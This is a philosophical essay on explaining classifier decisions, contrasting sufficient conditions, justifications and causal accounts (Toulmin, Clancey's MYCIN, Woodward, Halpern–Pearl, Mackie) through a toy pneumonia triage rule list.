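A more basic problem is that sufficient conditions are too easy to find. Since patients with identical records always get the same label, D's whole record is a sufficient condition for D's label. The same is true of every case and every classifier, including an incomprehensible neural network with millions of inputs. "The bank refused the loan because the application was exactly as it was" gives a sufficient condition but explains nothing.

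Dropping redundant features helps only when a case has them. C has none, because its smallest sufficient condition is its whole record. The same is true of every case for the classifier that checks for an even number of features.

An explanation can also be trivial because it is too general. Darwiche points out that if any condition can be an explanation, the weakest one that guarantees a label is the definition of that label. The explanation for D's "low" label would then be that D is one of the patients the function labels "low", and every other low-risk patient would get the same explanation.

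### Simple regions and their size

Mullins (2019), in *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier*, accepts that sufficiency alone is unhelpful, since an arbitrary collection of cases with the same label would provide it. Mullins also requires simplicity, so an explanation of a case's label is a region that is simple to define, contains the case, and has the same label at every point.

Mullins works with numerical features, so each case is a point in space, and uses balls (intervals in one dimension, discs in two) as the simple regions. The coverage of a ball is its radius, and the coverage of the classifier at a point is the least upper bound on the radii of the balls that explain that point's label. A larger ball gives a more general reason. If a tree has overfitted its training data and labels a tiny region "high" inside a large area of "low", cases in the tiny region will have little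 coverage and so only weak explanations.

The main theorem is that a classifier with at least two labels has infinite coverage at every point if and only if it is linear. A linear classifier here has two labels separated by a flat boundary, and Mullins sets aside the points on the boundary. For example, a point 2 units from the boundary can be covered by a ball of radius 99 whose centre is directly behind the point, 100 units from the boundary. The ball contains the point, which is 98 units from the centre, and doesn't reach the boundary. Coverage is infinite because the centre can be moved back any distance, which allows a ball of any radius.

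For the other direction, Mullins shows that ever larger balls around a shared point fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. If every point has infinite coverage, each label must contain a half-space. Two half-spaces that don't overlap have parallel boundaries and leave no room for a third, so there are only two labels. Any gap between them must be negligible, so the labels meet at a single flat boundary.

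Rules with two thresholds do worse by this measure. Suppose a classifier returns "high" when two measurements, x and y, are both above 0. For a case at (1, 1), the discs have to fit into the corner between the two thresholds, so their radius can't exceed 2 + √2, or about 3.4. Coverage falls towards zero as cases get closer to the corner. By contrast, the classifier that compares y with x, which trees can only approximate with a staircase, has infinite coverage everywhere off the diagonal.

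But this result depends on using balls. If the regions were rectangles, which rules with thresholds naturally describe, the whole corner would be one infinitely large region, and the classifier with two thresholds would do as well as a linear one. Mullins also notes that coverage depends on the scale of the features, so recording age in months rather than years could change which of two explanations counts as stronger. High coverage does not show that a classifier has learned anything true.

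Mullins (2023), in *The Shape of Explanations*, allows regions of other shapes and other measures of size. A classifier counts as explainable if every case, apart from a negligible set of edge cases, lies in a region of the chosen shape where the label is constant. For numerical features, the same classifiers are explainable whether the regions are balls or rectangles. A classifier that returns 1 for rational numbers and 0 for irrational ones is not explainable, because every interval contains both. Mullins conjectures that all classifiers in actual use are explainable. If so, the definition rules out almost nothing, and only the size of the regions distinguishes a good explanation from a poor one.

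Some methods, such as LORE and Anchors, look for such regions by trial and error. LORE fits a small tree to artificial cases. Anchors, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2018, tries out cases near the one in question and looks for a short rule under which a large enough share of them get the same label. The rules from either method may have exceptions.

Even rare exceptions can matter. Suppose only 4% of the patients with low blood pressure are like C and get "high". The rule "low blood pressure, so low risk" is then right 96% of the time, and could pass a 95% threshold as an explanation of B's label. Yet the only difference low blood pressure can make in the triage function is to turn "low" into "high".

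For yes-or-no features, a condition's size can be measured by counting the inputs that satisfy it. D's whole record covers one of the eight inputs, whereas "asthma" and "under 65" cover four each, so coverage gives a good reason to reject the whole record as a trivial explanation. But the count includes combinations that never occur. If the hospital also recorded whether patients are under 40, being under 40 would not be sufficient for "low" under the standard definition, because the inputs would include impossible patients who are both under 40 and over 65. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) proposes definitions that take into account constraints on which inputs are possible and compare explanations by their coverage.

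Mullins prefers to use the probability of each kind of case when it is known. If 10% of the hospital's patients have asthma and 30% are under 65, "under 65" has three times the coverage and becomes the better explanation of D's label. At a clinic that mostly treats people with asthma, the program would return the same label for D, but "asthma" would be the better explanation. So coverage can break the tie, but it depends on facts about other patients, which seem to have no bearing on whether D's asthma was a cause of D's label.

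## Reasons that justify a decision

A smallest sufficient condition shows that certain features guarantee a label under the rules, but not that the label is right. Suppose the hospital's programmers had mistakenly swapped "high" and "low" throughout the triage list. Every patient would still have the same smallest sufficient conditions, and nurses could still deduce every label from the rules, but the program would call C low risk and everyone else high risk.

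People use "argument" both for a deduction of this kind and for a case that a decision is right. The deduction shows only that the program returned a certain label. A justification has to give reasons to think that the patient really is at high or low risk, or that the staff should act on the label.

### Two kinds of why-question

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel separated explanation-seeking questions, about why something is so, from reason-seeking questions, about why anyone should believe it is so. Hempel thought a good answer to the first kind also answers the second, because it shows that the event was to be expected. But a good reason to believe something need not explain it. For example, the reddened light of distant galaxies is a good reason to believe they are moving away from us, but it doesn't explain why they are.

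Suppose a doctor sees patient A's label and asks, "Why low?" A's record and Rule 1 explain why the program returned "low", but the doctor can already see that it did. The doctor probably wants a reason to believe that A will survive, and the deduction from the rules doesn't provide one.

Even a good reason for this belief may not settle what to do. Two doctors could agree that 5% of patients like A die and still disagree about sending A home, because they differ on how bad it would be to refuse a bed to someone who needed one. Hempel's reason-seeking questions are about belief, so justifying a decision often requires more than answering them.

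### Data, warrant and backing

Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) helps show what a rule leaves out. In Toulmin's main example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject and gives as data that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant, which permits the step from the data to the claim, is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. If someone challenges the warrant, its defender can cite the nationality laws as backing. Toulmin also allows for exceptions, such as Harry's having become an American citizen.

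A rule that applies to a patient looks like a warrant, but it can be a warrant for two different claims.

| | Claim: the program returned "low" for A | Claim: A is at low risk of dying |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A's record shows asthma | A has asthma |
| Warrant | The program returns "low" for every record that shows asthma | Pneumonia patients with asthma are at low risk |
| Backing | The program's code | Medical or statistical evidence, which the list doesn't contain |

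The hospital has everything Toulmin asks for to support the claim about the program, but for the claim about A's health, the list supplies only data and a warrant, with no backing. The order of the rules provides something like Toulmin's exceptions, since Rule 2 applies only to patients without asthma. But a reader can't learn from the list why asthma should be an exception.

### The tetracycline rule

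William Clancey ran into this problem with MYCIN, the expert system for choosing antimicrobial drugs. MYCIN performed well, so he tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a second program, GUIDON. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes how surprisingly little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

During a consultation, MYCIN might ask whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. If the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN displayed the rule that needed the answer. If the doctor typed WHY again, it displayed the rule that used the first rule's conclusion, and so on up the chain. In Clancey's example the chain ends with a rule about patients who have bacterial meningitis and take corticosteroids, which suggests *E. coli* or one of two other bacteria as the cause. MYCIN had no information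 about what steroids have to do with these bacteria. (Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.)

Clancey's best-known example is much simpler: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Anyone who knows a patient's age can apply this rule without error, so it is about as comprehensible as a rule can be. Yet in April 1975, a few months after joining the project, Clancey wrote an essay asking why the rule was so difficult to understand. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls knowing what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

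Clancey explains why doctors shouldn't prescribe tetracycline to children through a chain of reasoning that MYCIN did not contain. The drug binds to growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, which is an undesirable change to the body. The first steps are chemistry and physiology, but the last ones depend on how much people mind having black teeth.

A doctor who knows the reasons for a rule also knows when to break it. Tetracycline can discolour a child's teeth, but it may still be worth giving if the infection might kill the child. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell this case from an ordinary one.

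In another of Clancey's cases, meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally had to travel to the San Joaquin Valley to catch it, but this time unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. MYCIN's rules couldn't diagnose these patients, but a doctor who understood how the infection spreads could work out what had happened, since only the route was new.

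### What counts as backing for a rule

Clancey found that the doctors who wrote MYCIN's rules often did not have in mind the reasons that the rules left out. When asked to justify rules that they believed and followed, doctors very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. Part of being an expert seems to be no longer needing the reasons for ordinary cases.

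A satisfying explanation of a rule doesn't always justify it. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Researchers have since discredited this account, but Clancey says it is still a useful way to remember the rule. So it may help students apply the rule correctly while giving them a false reason to believe it.

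Clancey distinguishes four kinds of justification for rules. Some rules rest on identifying properties, such as the features of a type of bacterium, some on definitions, and some on common knowledge, such as the fact that male patients aren't pregnant. For these three kinds, it is usually enough to point to the property, definition or fact. Causal rules, such as the tetracycline rule, need more, and there is no obvious place to stop. Asking which molecules bind to the bone, for example, soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thinks people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, such as the fact that people don't want black teeth.

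Even within a single rule, conditions may need different kinds of justification. One of MYCIN's rules applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. Alcoholism is included because it makes infection more likely, while the age condition keeps MYCIN from asking about children's drinking, on the assumption that children aren't alcoholics. The rule doesn't show this difference. According to Clancey, the numbers attached to MYCIN's conclusions, such as 0.4 for *E. coli*, often reflect both the evidence and how important it is to consider an organism when choosing a treatment. A doctor could therefore accept the medical basis for a number but object to the value judgment in it.

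### Adding the missing reasons

Clancey wrote a program that added some of the missing medical knowledge to MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, the program explained that alcoholics have weaker defences and may breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry bacteria to the lungs. The reader still had to know how bacteria get from the lungs to the lining of the brain.

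Clancey also rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which stored medical facts separately from general strategies, such as considering common causes before unusual ones. This separation made it possible to explain why a program asks its questions in a certain order, which is different from explaining why its rules are correct. None of the other expert systems Clancey surveyed in 1983 contained justifications for their rules.

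William Swartout's XPLAIN, also from 1983, went further. Swartout gave it a causal model of the heart drug digitalis and general principles of treatment. XPLAIN used these to write an advisory program, keeping a record of how it derived each part. If a doctor asked why the program lowered the dose for patients with high blood calcium, XPLAIN could answer that calcium and digitalis both make the heart more likely to beat irregularly, which can be fatal. XPLAIN could supply this backing because it had used it to derive the rules.

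In the 1993 retrospective, Clancey no longer treats such reasons as objective proof that a rule is correct. People can construct any number of rationales for or against a rule as circumstances change, so Clancey prefers to record why the designers chose it, including what was wrong with the version it replaced. This helps whoever maintains the program, but a patient is more likely to care whether the current rule is right, and would find the history of the tetracycline rule less useful than the fact about teeth.

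### Rules that no one wrote

MYCIN's rules came from doctors, so Clancey could go back to the doctors to learn what the rules were for, which took many hours. A learner such as CORELS derives its rules from data, so there are no such reasons to recover. If CORELS had produced the triage list, the support for Rule 1 would be that enough patients like A had survived.

This counts as backing, since Toulmin accepted statistics as one kind. It gives a doctor some reason to expect that similar patients in the same hospital will live. But it doesn't help the doctor decide when to break the rule, which depends on why those patients lived, and in particular on whether the rule reflects a real cause.

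A classifier's track record might also justify relying on its decisions. *Beyond transparency* (2025) criticises the assumption that people must inspect an algorithm's inner workings to be justified in believing its output. It defends a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it. By this standard, a hospital could have good reason to trust a reliable classifier even if nobody understands how it works.

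Reliability is relevant, but an overall success rate may be weak support for a particular label. If patients like A are rare, the triage list could be wrong about all of them and still have an excellent record. A doctor who can read the list can see from Rule 1 which group's results to check.

### Whether explanations should justify

Researchers disagree about whether explanations of automated decisions should also justify them. Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that interpretability is often only a means to other ends, such as justification or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve them. Krishnan also argues that a causal account of how an algorithm reached its output is not the same as a justification. In a neural network, an input triggers a pathway that doesn't correspond neatly to reasons for the output. Krishnan compares this to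 asking people why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired, according to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the same title.

Krishnan's point seems to hold for rule lists too, although it is easier to overlook there because A's label comes from a sentence that sounds like a reason. The imagined rule that labels every left-handed patient "high" is readable, but it gives no reason to think that those patients are in danger.

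In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli is more optimistic about explanations. Suppose a town council bans tall buildings. People could judge the ban by knowing the two or three considerations that persuaded most councillors, such as a belief that tall buildings would spoil the local parks, without knowing what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that when a machine does a job that people used to do, we should normally judge its decisions by the same standard. The explanation can treat the machine as if it had beliefs and goals, provided the explanation is brief and lets people predict fairly reliably what the machine would do with other inputs. Such predictions help to check that the cited considerations really influenced the decision.

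Zerilli's clearest example is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. The short explanation "There was snow, so it was a wolf" is enough for anyone to reject the classifier's reason. Similarly, people could challenge a high reoffending score if they learned that it depended on their Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing.

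However, Zerilli claims only that such explanations let people who already know the field assess whether a decision is right, not that they show it to be right. So those people have to supply the backing themselves. This works for the wolves because everyone knows that snow isn't part of a wolf. It works less well for Rule 1. Zerilli accepts that people may know a system's reason without knowing what to make of it, and gives a correlation between asthma and recovery from pneumonia as an example of a baffling finding that needs further explanation. Zerilli thinks it would be rash to dismiss a correlation just because it is counterintuitive when no explanation is available.

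This seems the right way to describe what a displayed rule contributes. The triage list is short and predicts the program's output perfectly, so it meets both of Zerilli's conditions, and it does so without any mention of beliefs. A doctor who knows enough can use it to find fault with a decision, but one who doesn't know why asthma should lower the risk learns only what to investigate, not whether to agree.

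Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects Zerilli's suggestion that these methods reveal a model's reasons. The disagreement matters less for a rule list, because someone who denies that the triage program has reasons can still use its rules to check whether there are good reasons for its labels.

### Asking for a justification instead

Babic and Cohen (2024) argued that current explanation methods often can't reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support judgments such as blame. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose asking for a justification directly instead of searching for the machine's reasons. Their proposal is based on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act.

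Babic and colleagues give the example of John, who donates blood to find out whether he has a blood-borne disease. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk. Conversely, a decision may have a good justification that doesn't describe what moved the person who made it. When American appeal judges review a trial, they consider whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether the judge privately favours prosecutors. Babic and colleagues think we should treat algorithms the same way.

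Suppose an algorithm ranks patients waiting for a kidney, and Tom is near the bottom. Babic and colleagues think Tom is owed a morally acceptable reason for his position. This reason might refer to how badly he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed and how long he would live afterwards. It might also include principles that hold whatever the consequences, such as never considering race. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate this justification, so people would have to work it out.

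The proposal correctly separates the two questions, but it may separate them too sharply. Suppose Tom's medical condition would justify his low position, but the algorithm put him there because he drives a red sports car. The normative reasons for his rank would be just as good, yet Tom could fairly complain about how he got it. Babic and colleagues use almost the same example to show that a transparent algorithm can be untrustworthy. They also say that a justification may have to cover the process as well as the results, and that an appeal judge would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. To justify the process, someone has to know what it was. A readable rule list can show them, though it can't supply the justification.

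Babic and colleagues still favour simple, readable models when they perform well enough, and they think justifiability is less of a concern for these models. The tetracycline rule gives reason to doubt this, because it is far simpler than any model they discuss, yet people could read it for years without learning what justified it.

The demand for justification takes several forms. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, ask for algorithms that can themselves help people understand why a decision is correct. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, want the people affected to hear how the decision serves the system's goals and principles, because a description of how the system works doesn't directly address whether its decisions are legitimate. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence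 In Law* (2026) gives a more concrete account for credit scoring, in which a lender should set out the facts of the case and the relevant terms of the law and the contract, and connect them in an argument that both the applicant and a supervising authority can assess.

European law mostly requires less than a justification. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. A complex formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a contrastive explanation. The ruling doesn't require proof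 that the score was right. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including ones for credit scoring and emergency triage, can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. These elements may well include the organisation's reasons, so Article 86 comes closer to requiring a justification, but it doesn't expressly require the reasons to be good ones. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define high-risk systems until as late as December 2027.

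## Causes of the classifier's output

The EU court suggested telling people how different data would have changed a decision, which tells them something about what caused it. On the causal view, every explanation must provide information about causes. Explaining patient A's label means identifying what made it "low" rather than "high". These are causes of the program's output, and they may have nothing to do with why people die of pneumonia.

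### Following the process

Salmon, who denied that explanations are arguments, thought that explaining an event means tracing the physical processes that led to it and the interactions between them. He counted a process as causal if it can carry a mark. If someone scratches a moving car, the car carries the scratch down the road. But if a spot of light moves across a wall and someone holds a red filter against the wall, the spot turns red only at the filter, so its movement isn't a causal process.

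Buijsman reports in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (2026) that Erasmus and colleagues applied this account to a neural network that reads mammograms. They described each layer's operations as causal processes and the signals between layers as causal interactions. One could describe the triage program the same way. A nurse's keystrokes change the computer's memory, the processor compares the stored values with Rule 1, and "low" appears on the screen.

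This account is true, but it includes too much. A's name passes through the same circuits as the asthma entry, and a misspelling in the name would reach the screen just as reliably. To explain the label, we need to know which stored facts it depended on, and we can't learn that by following the signals.

### Changing one thing and leaving the rest

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) answers this with interventions. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if an intervention that changes X also changes Y. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, quotes Woodward's four conditions for I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

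1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch, so that for some values of I, X depends only on I and no longer on its usual causes.
3. I affects Y only through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that doesn't work through X.

Suppose a technician changes A's asthma entry from "yes" to "no" to test whether the entry affects A's label. Condition 2 holds because the entry now depends on the technician and not on A's lungs. Condition 3 would fail if editing the asthma field also cleared the blood pressure field, since the missing blood pressure might change the label. Condition 4 would fail if the technician edited only the records of older patients and compared them with everyone else's, because age also affects the label.

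Woodward uses interventions to define a minimal explanation. Suppose we want to explain why Y has the value y. The explanans consists of a generalisation G, which relates changes in X to changes in Y, and the statement that X has the value x. It explains why Y has the value y if:

- the explanans and the explanandum are at least approximately true;
- according to G, Y takes the value y under an intervention that sets X to x;
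- some intervention would change X to a different value x′, and G correctly gives the different value y′ that Y would then take.

A's asthma meets these conditions, and the program's rules are the generalisation. When the asthma entry is "yes", the program outputs "low". Changing the entry to "no" makes A's record identical to C's, and the label becomes "high". A's name fails the last condition because changing it would not change the label.

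Interventions also settle the direction of explanation, which was a problem for the deductive account. One can deduce A's asthma from A's label, age and blood pressure, but overwriting the label with "high" does not change the asthma entry. The same test settles the direction in the single-feature program, where Kitcher's method of counting patterns gave a tie. It also shows that birth-control pills do not explain why John Jones is not pregnant, since he would not become pregnant if he stopped taking them.

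Woodward holds that a good explanation answers many questions about what would have happened if things had been different. These questions are unusually easy to answer about a classifier. Watson and Floridi point out in *The Explanation Game* that querying a trained model again requires very few resources. Anyone with access to the program can change the asthma entry in a patient's record and see what happens to the output, whereas doctors can't remove the patient's asthma to see what happens.

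Counterfactual explanations, which Sandra Wachter and colleagues popularised in 2017, are a common use of this idea. They describe the closest altered case that would have got a different label, such as A without asthma. Any of three changes would give C a different label, so which altered case is closest depends on how one measures closeness. Being two years younger seems a small change if C is 66, but normal blood pressure may be closer if C is 90.

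Buijsman argues that these explanations provide less than Woodward wants, because they present one altered case without a generalisation that covers a range of cases. Local rules such as those Anchors finds often cover many cases with the same label but don't show how the label would change. The triage list covers a range of cases and also shows how the label would change, at least for a reader who can work out the alterations.

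However, an explanation can meet Woodward's conditions and still be useless. Watson and Floridi imagine that Alice wants to know why a neural network labelled a photograph "cat", and Bob writes out the network's complete formula, with about a hundred layers and a million parameters in each. The formula is accurate and predicts what the network would output if a dog replaced the cat. But Alice can't use it to answer any question about an altered photograph without running the program. So comprehensibility still matters on the causal account, as a requirement on how people state the generalisation.

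What counts as a cause also depends on which variables one considers. Watson and Floridi discuss models that use an applicant's postcode but not the applicant's race. If we change the race and keep the postcode, the prediction stays the same, so race does not seem to be a cause. But if we include the influence of race on where people live, changing the race may change the postcode and therefore the prediction.

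### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The simplest way to decide whether something caused a particular event is the but-for test, which lawyers use. Something passes the test if the event would not have happened without it, as A's asthma does. But the test gives the wrong answer when a backup would have produced the same event, which philosophers call pre-emption. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw clearly caused the bottle to shatter, but it fails the test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown.

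Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that handles such cases, and revised it in 2005. The definition uses a causal model M, made up of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on others. A context u fixes everything that comes from outside the model. The notation [X ← x′] means setting X to x′ regardless of its equation, and (M, u) ⊨ φ means φ is true in model M and context u.

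In Halpern's 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions, where X may stand for several variables at once:

- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- **AC2.** There are a set W of variables, whose actual values are w, and an alternative setting x′ of X such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

The cause and the effect must both have happened. The effect would not have happened if the cause had been different and certain other facts had stayed as they actually were. The cause must also include nothing superfluous. Without this last condition (AC3), if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

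To apply this to the bottle, the model needs variables for whose rock hits it as well as for who throws, because a model with only the throws and the bottle can't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws. Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Billy's rock didn't actually hit. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we take away Billy's throw, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whatever else we hold fixed, so Billy's throw isn't a cause.

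The 2001 and 2005 versions also allow situations in which other variables have values they didn't actually have, such as one where Billy doesn't throw, and add further conditions to limit this. Every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions. Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the older ones. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and hopes only to show that this one is useful.

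### Features that feed one output

In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) apply the definition to classifiers. In the simplest version, which they take from Mothilal and colleagues (2021), the model has one layer of features that all feed a single output variable. No feature affects another, so the others stay the same when one is altered, and holding them fixed adds nothing. An actual cause is therefore a minimal set of features whose alteration can change the label, which computer scientists call a contrastive explanation. The three actual causes of C's "high" are the lack of asthma, the age and the low blood pressure.

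Chockler and Halpern also define a sufficient cause as a set of actual feature values that guarantees the label in every context, contains nothing redundant, and includes part of an actual cause. They prove that the third requirement follows from the first two if the features are independent and some input gets a different label. For such a classifier, the sufficient causes of a label are therefore its minimal sufficient conditions, which Chockler and Halpern count as explanations.

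Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election with three voters, in which a candidate needs only one vote to win. Two people vote for the candidate and the third abstains. Neither vote is an actual cause by itself, because the candidate would have won without it, but the two votes together are. Yet each vote explains the win on its own, since it guarantees the win and is part of an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern prefer this result to that of Mothilal and colleagues, who don't accept a single vote as an explanation because they require an explanation to contain a whole actual cause.

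The label "low" works the same way as this election. Having asthma, being under 65 and not having low blood pressure are each enough for it, and D has asthma and is under 65. So in this model D's asthma and age are both parts of one cause, and either explains the label. The two nurses who disagreed about whether D got "low" because of the asthma would have no way to settle their disagreement.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker kind of sufficiency. Its tool, ReX, searches for a smallest set of pixels that keeps the original label when every other pixel is replaced with a preset value. ReX only approximates such sets, because computing them exactly would take too long. The sets it finds average 3% to 5% of the image.

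For the triage program, the preset values could be another patient's. If they are B's, "65 or over" is enough to explain C's label, because putting C's age into B's record gives "high". If they are A's, "no asthma" is enough. But C's smallest sufficient condition contains all three features, because it has to guarantee "high" whatever the values of the other features. Chockler and colleagues prove that their explanations correspond to actual causes, but these are causes of the masked image's label. With B's values, B's being under 65 is the actual cause of B not getting "high".

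### Patient D and the order of the rules

The model with one layer of features leaves out the order in which the program checks its rules. For D, the program finds asthma, applies Rule 1 and stops without ever checking D's age. This makes D's asthma look like Suzy's rock. We can represent the order by adding a variable for each rule:

- Rule 1 applies if the record shows asthma.
- Rule 2 applies if Rule 1 doesn't and the record shows an age of 65 or over and low blood pressure.
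- Rule 3 applies if neither Rule 1 nor Rule 2 does.
- The label is "low" if Rule 1 or Rule 3 applies.

Rule 3 is the backup, which would have given D "low" without the asthma but didn't apply. If we hold fixed that Rule 3 didn't apply and remove the asthma, no rule gives D "low", so the asthma is an actual cause by itself. D's age is not, because Rule 1 would still apply if D were older, whatever else we held fixed.

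The tree that tests age first computes the same function but reverses this result, so the age is the cause and the asthma is the backup. The nurses would have to find out how the program works to settle their disagreement.

Unlike a rock missing its target, a default rule failing to apply is not an ordinary event. If we remove D's asthma and hold Rule 3 back, no rule applies, and the program returns no label rather than "high". To get "high", we would have to change D's age as well. So if the nurse wants to know why D got "low" and not "high", the cause is again the asthma and the age together, even in the model that includes the order of the rules. "Because of the asthma" is a good answer to how the program arrived at "low", but it is misleading if the nurse takes it to mean that D would otherwise have got "high".

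Chockler and Halpern describe a similar case with two pixels. Turning on one pixel switches the other off, and the classifier labels the image "active" if either is on. They report that current methods ignore such connections. Chockler and colleagues argue that ignoring them is acceptable for ordinary images, because covering one part of a picture doesn't change the rest. In the triage list, however, pre-emption can occur even if the features are independent, because the connection is between the rules.

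### Parts of sufficient conditions

The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that what people call a cause is usually an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Suppose a short circuit sets a house on fire. The short circuit isn't sufficient by itself, because a fire also needs flammable material nearby. But it is a non-redundant part of a sufficient set of conditions. That set wasn't necessary, since fires can start in other ways.

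The rule list that CORELS found for predicting reoffending contains an example. A man of 19 with no prior offences gets "yes", and his age and sex together are a smallest sufficient condition for that output. Being male isn't sufficient on its own, because a man of 40 with no prior offences gets "no". It isn't redundant, because a woman of 19 with no prior offences also gets "no". Age and sex together aren't necessary, because anyone with more than three prior offences gets "yes".

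Every member of a smallest sufficient condition is non-redundant, since otherwise one could make the condition smaller. The other parts of Mackie's definition don't always hold. C's three features are necessary for "high" as well as sufficient, and asthma is sufficient for "low" by itself. Mackie allows for these limiting cases by requiring that a cause be "at least" an INUS condition.

For a single event, Mackie also requires that every sufficient condition present included the supposed cause. D's age was sufficient without D's asthma, so the asthma didn't cause the label, and by the same reasoning neither did the age. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more permissive test, called NESS, which counts as a cause any necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that were present. By this test, both the asthma and the age are causes. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*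 (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of this test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition of that time. These conditions hold for all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered.

Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), combines causes with arguments. He starts with a deduction of the event whose steps follow the causal process that produced it, then removes premises as long as the rest still imply the event. The remaining premises describe what made a difference to whether the event occurred.

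Strevens's procedure resembles finding a smallest sufficient condition by dropping one feature at a time, but that algorithm starts with D's whole record and may end with "under 65". Strevens would have to start with what the triage program did, which was to find asthma, apply Rule 1 and return "low". D's age isn't part of this process, so only the asthma can remain. The asthma makes a difference to the deduction even though removing it from D's record would leave the label unchanged. Strevens also makes premises more general where possible, such as by replacing "71" with "65 or over", but he does not join different causal routes with "or", which excludes Darwiche's complete reason for D's label, "asthma or under 65".

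The tests give these answers about which features caused D's label:

| Test | What the test considers | Asthma | Under 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | features and label | no | no |
| Mackie, for a single event | features and label | no | no |
| NESS | features and label | yes | yes |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | features and label | yes | yes |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 | features and label | only together with age | only together with asthma |
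| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 | features, ordered rules and label | yes | no |
| Strevens | the steps the program took | yes | no |

The tests that use only features and labels give conflicting results, but each gives the same result for the asthma as for the age. This is correct, because the two have the same effect on the decision function's output for patients with low blood pressure, and only the order of the rules distinguishes them.

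### Degrees of necessity and sufficiency

A feature can also matter to a label without guaranteeing it or being indispensable. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, therefore measure both by degrees. Let *c* be a property that a case *z* may have, and let c(z) = 1 mean that it does. The probabilities of sufficiency and necessity for a label *y* are:

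PS(c, y) = P(f(z) = y | c(z) = 1)

PN(c, y) = P(c(z) = 1 | f(z) = y)

PS is the share of cases with the property that get the label, and PN is the share of cases with the label that have the property. Both depend on what Watson and colleagues call the context, a probability distribution over the cases that the user wants to compare. If the eight triage inputs are equally likely, the values are:

| Property | Label | PS | PN |
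|---|---|---|---|
| asthma | low | 1 | 4/7 |
| asthma or under 65 | low | 1 | 6/7 |
| no asthma | high | 1/4 | 1 |
| 65 or over, with low blood pressure | high | 1/2 | 1 |
| no asthma, 65 or over, with low blood pressure | high | 1 | 1 |

Pearl had defined the probability of necessity differently, as the chance that the effect would have been absent if someone had removed the cause, given that both were present:

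nec(x, y) = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y)

Here x′ and y′ mean that the cause and the effect are absent, and the subscript marks an intervention. Four inputs include asthma, and all of them get "low". Removing the asthma would change only A's label, so Pearl's measure is 1/4, compared with a PN of 4/7. Pearl's measure is closer to what a nurse would mean by calling the asthma a cause, because it measures how often the asthma was decisive, whereas PN measures how common asthma is among the low-risk inputs.

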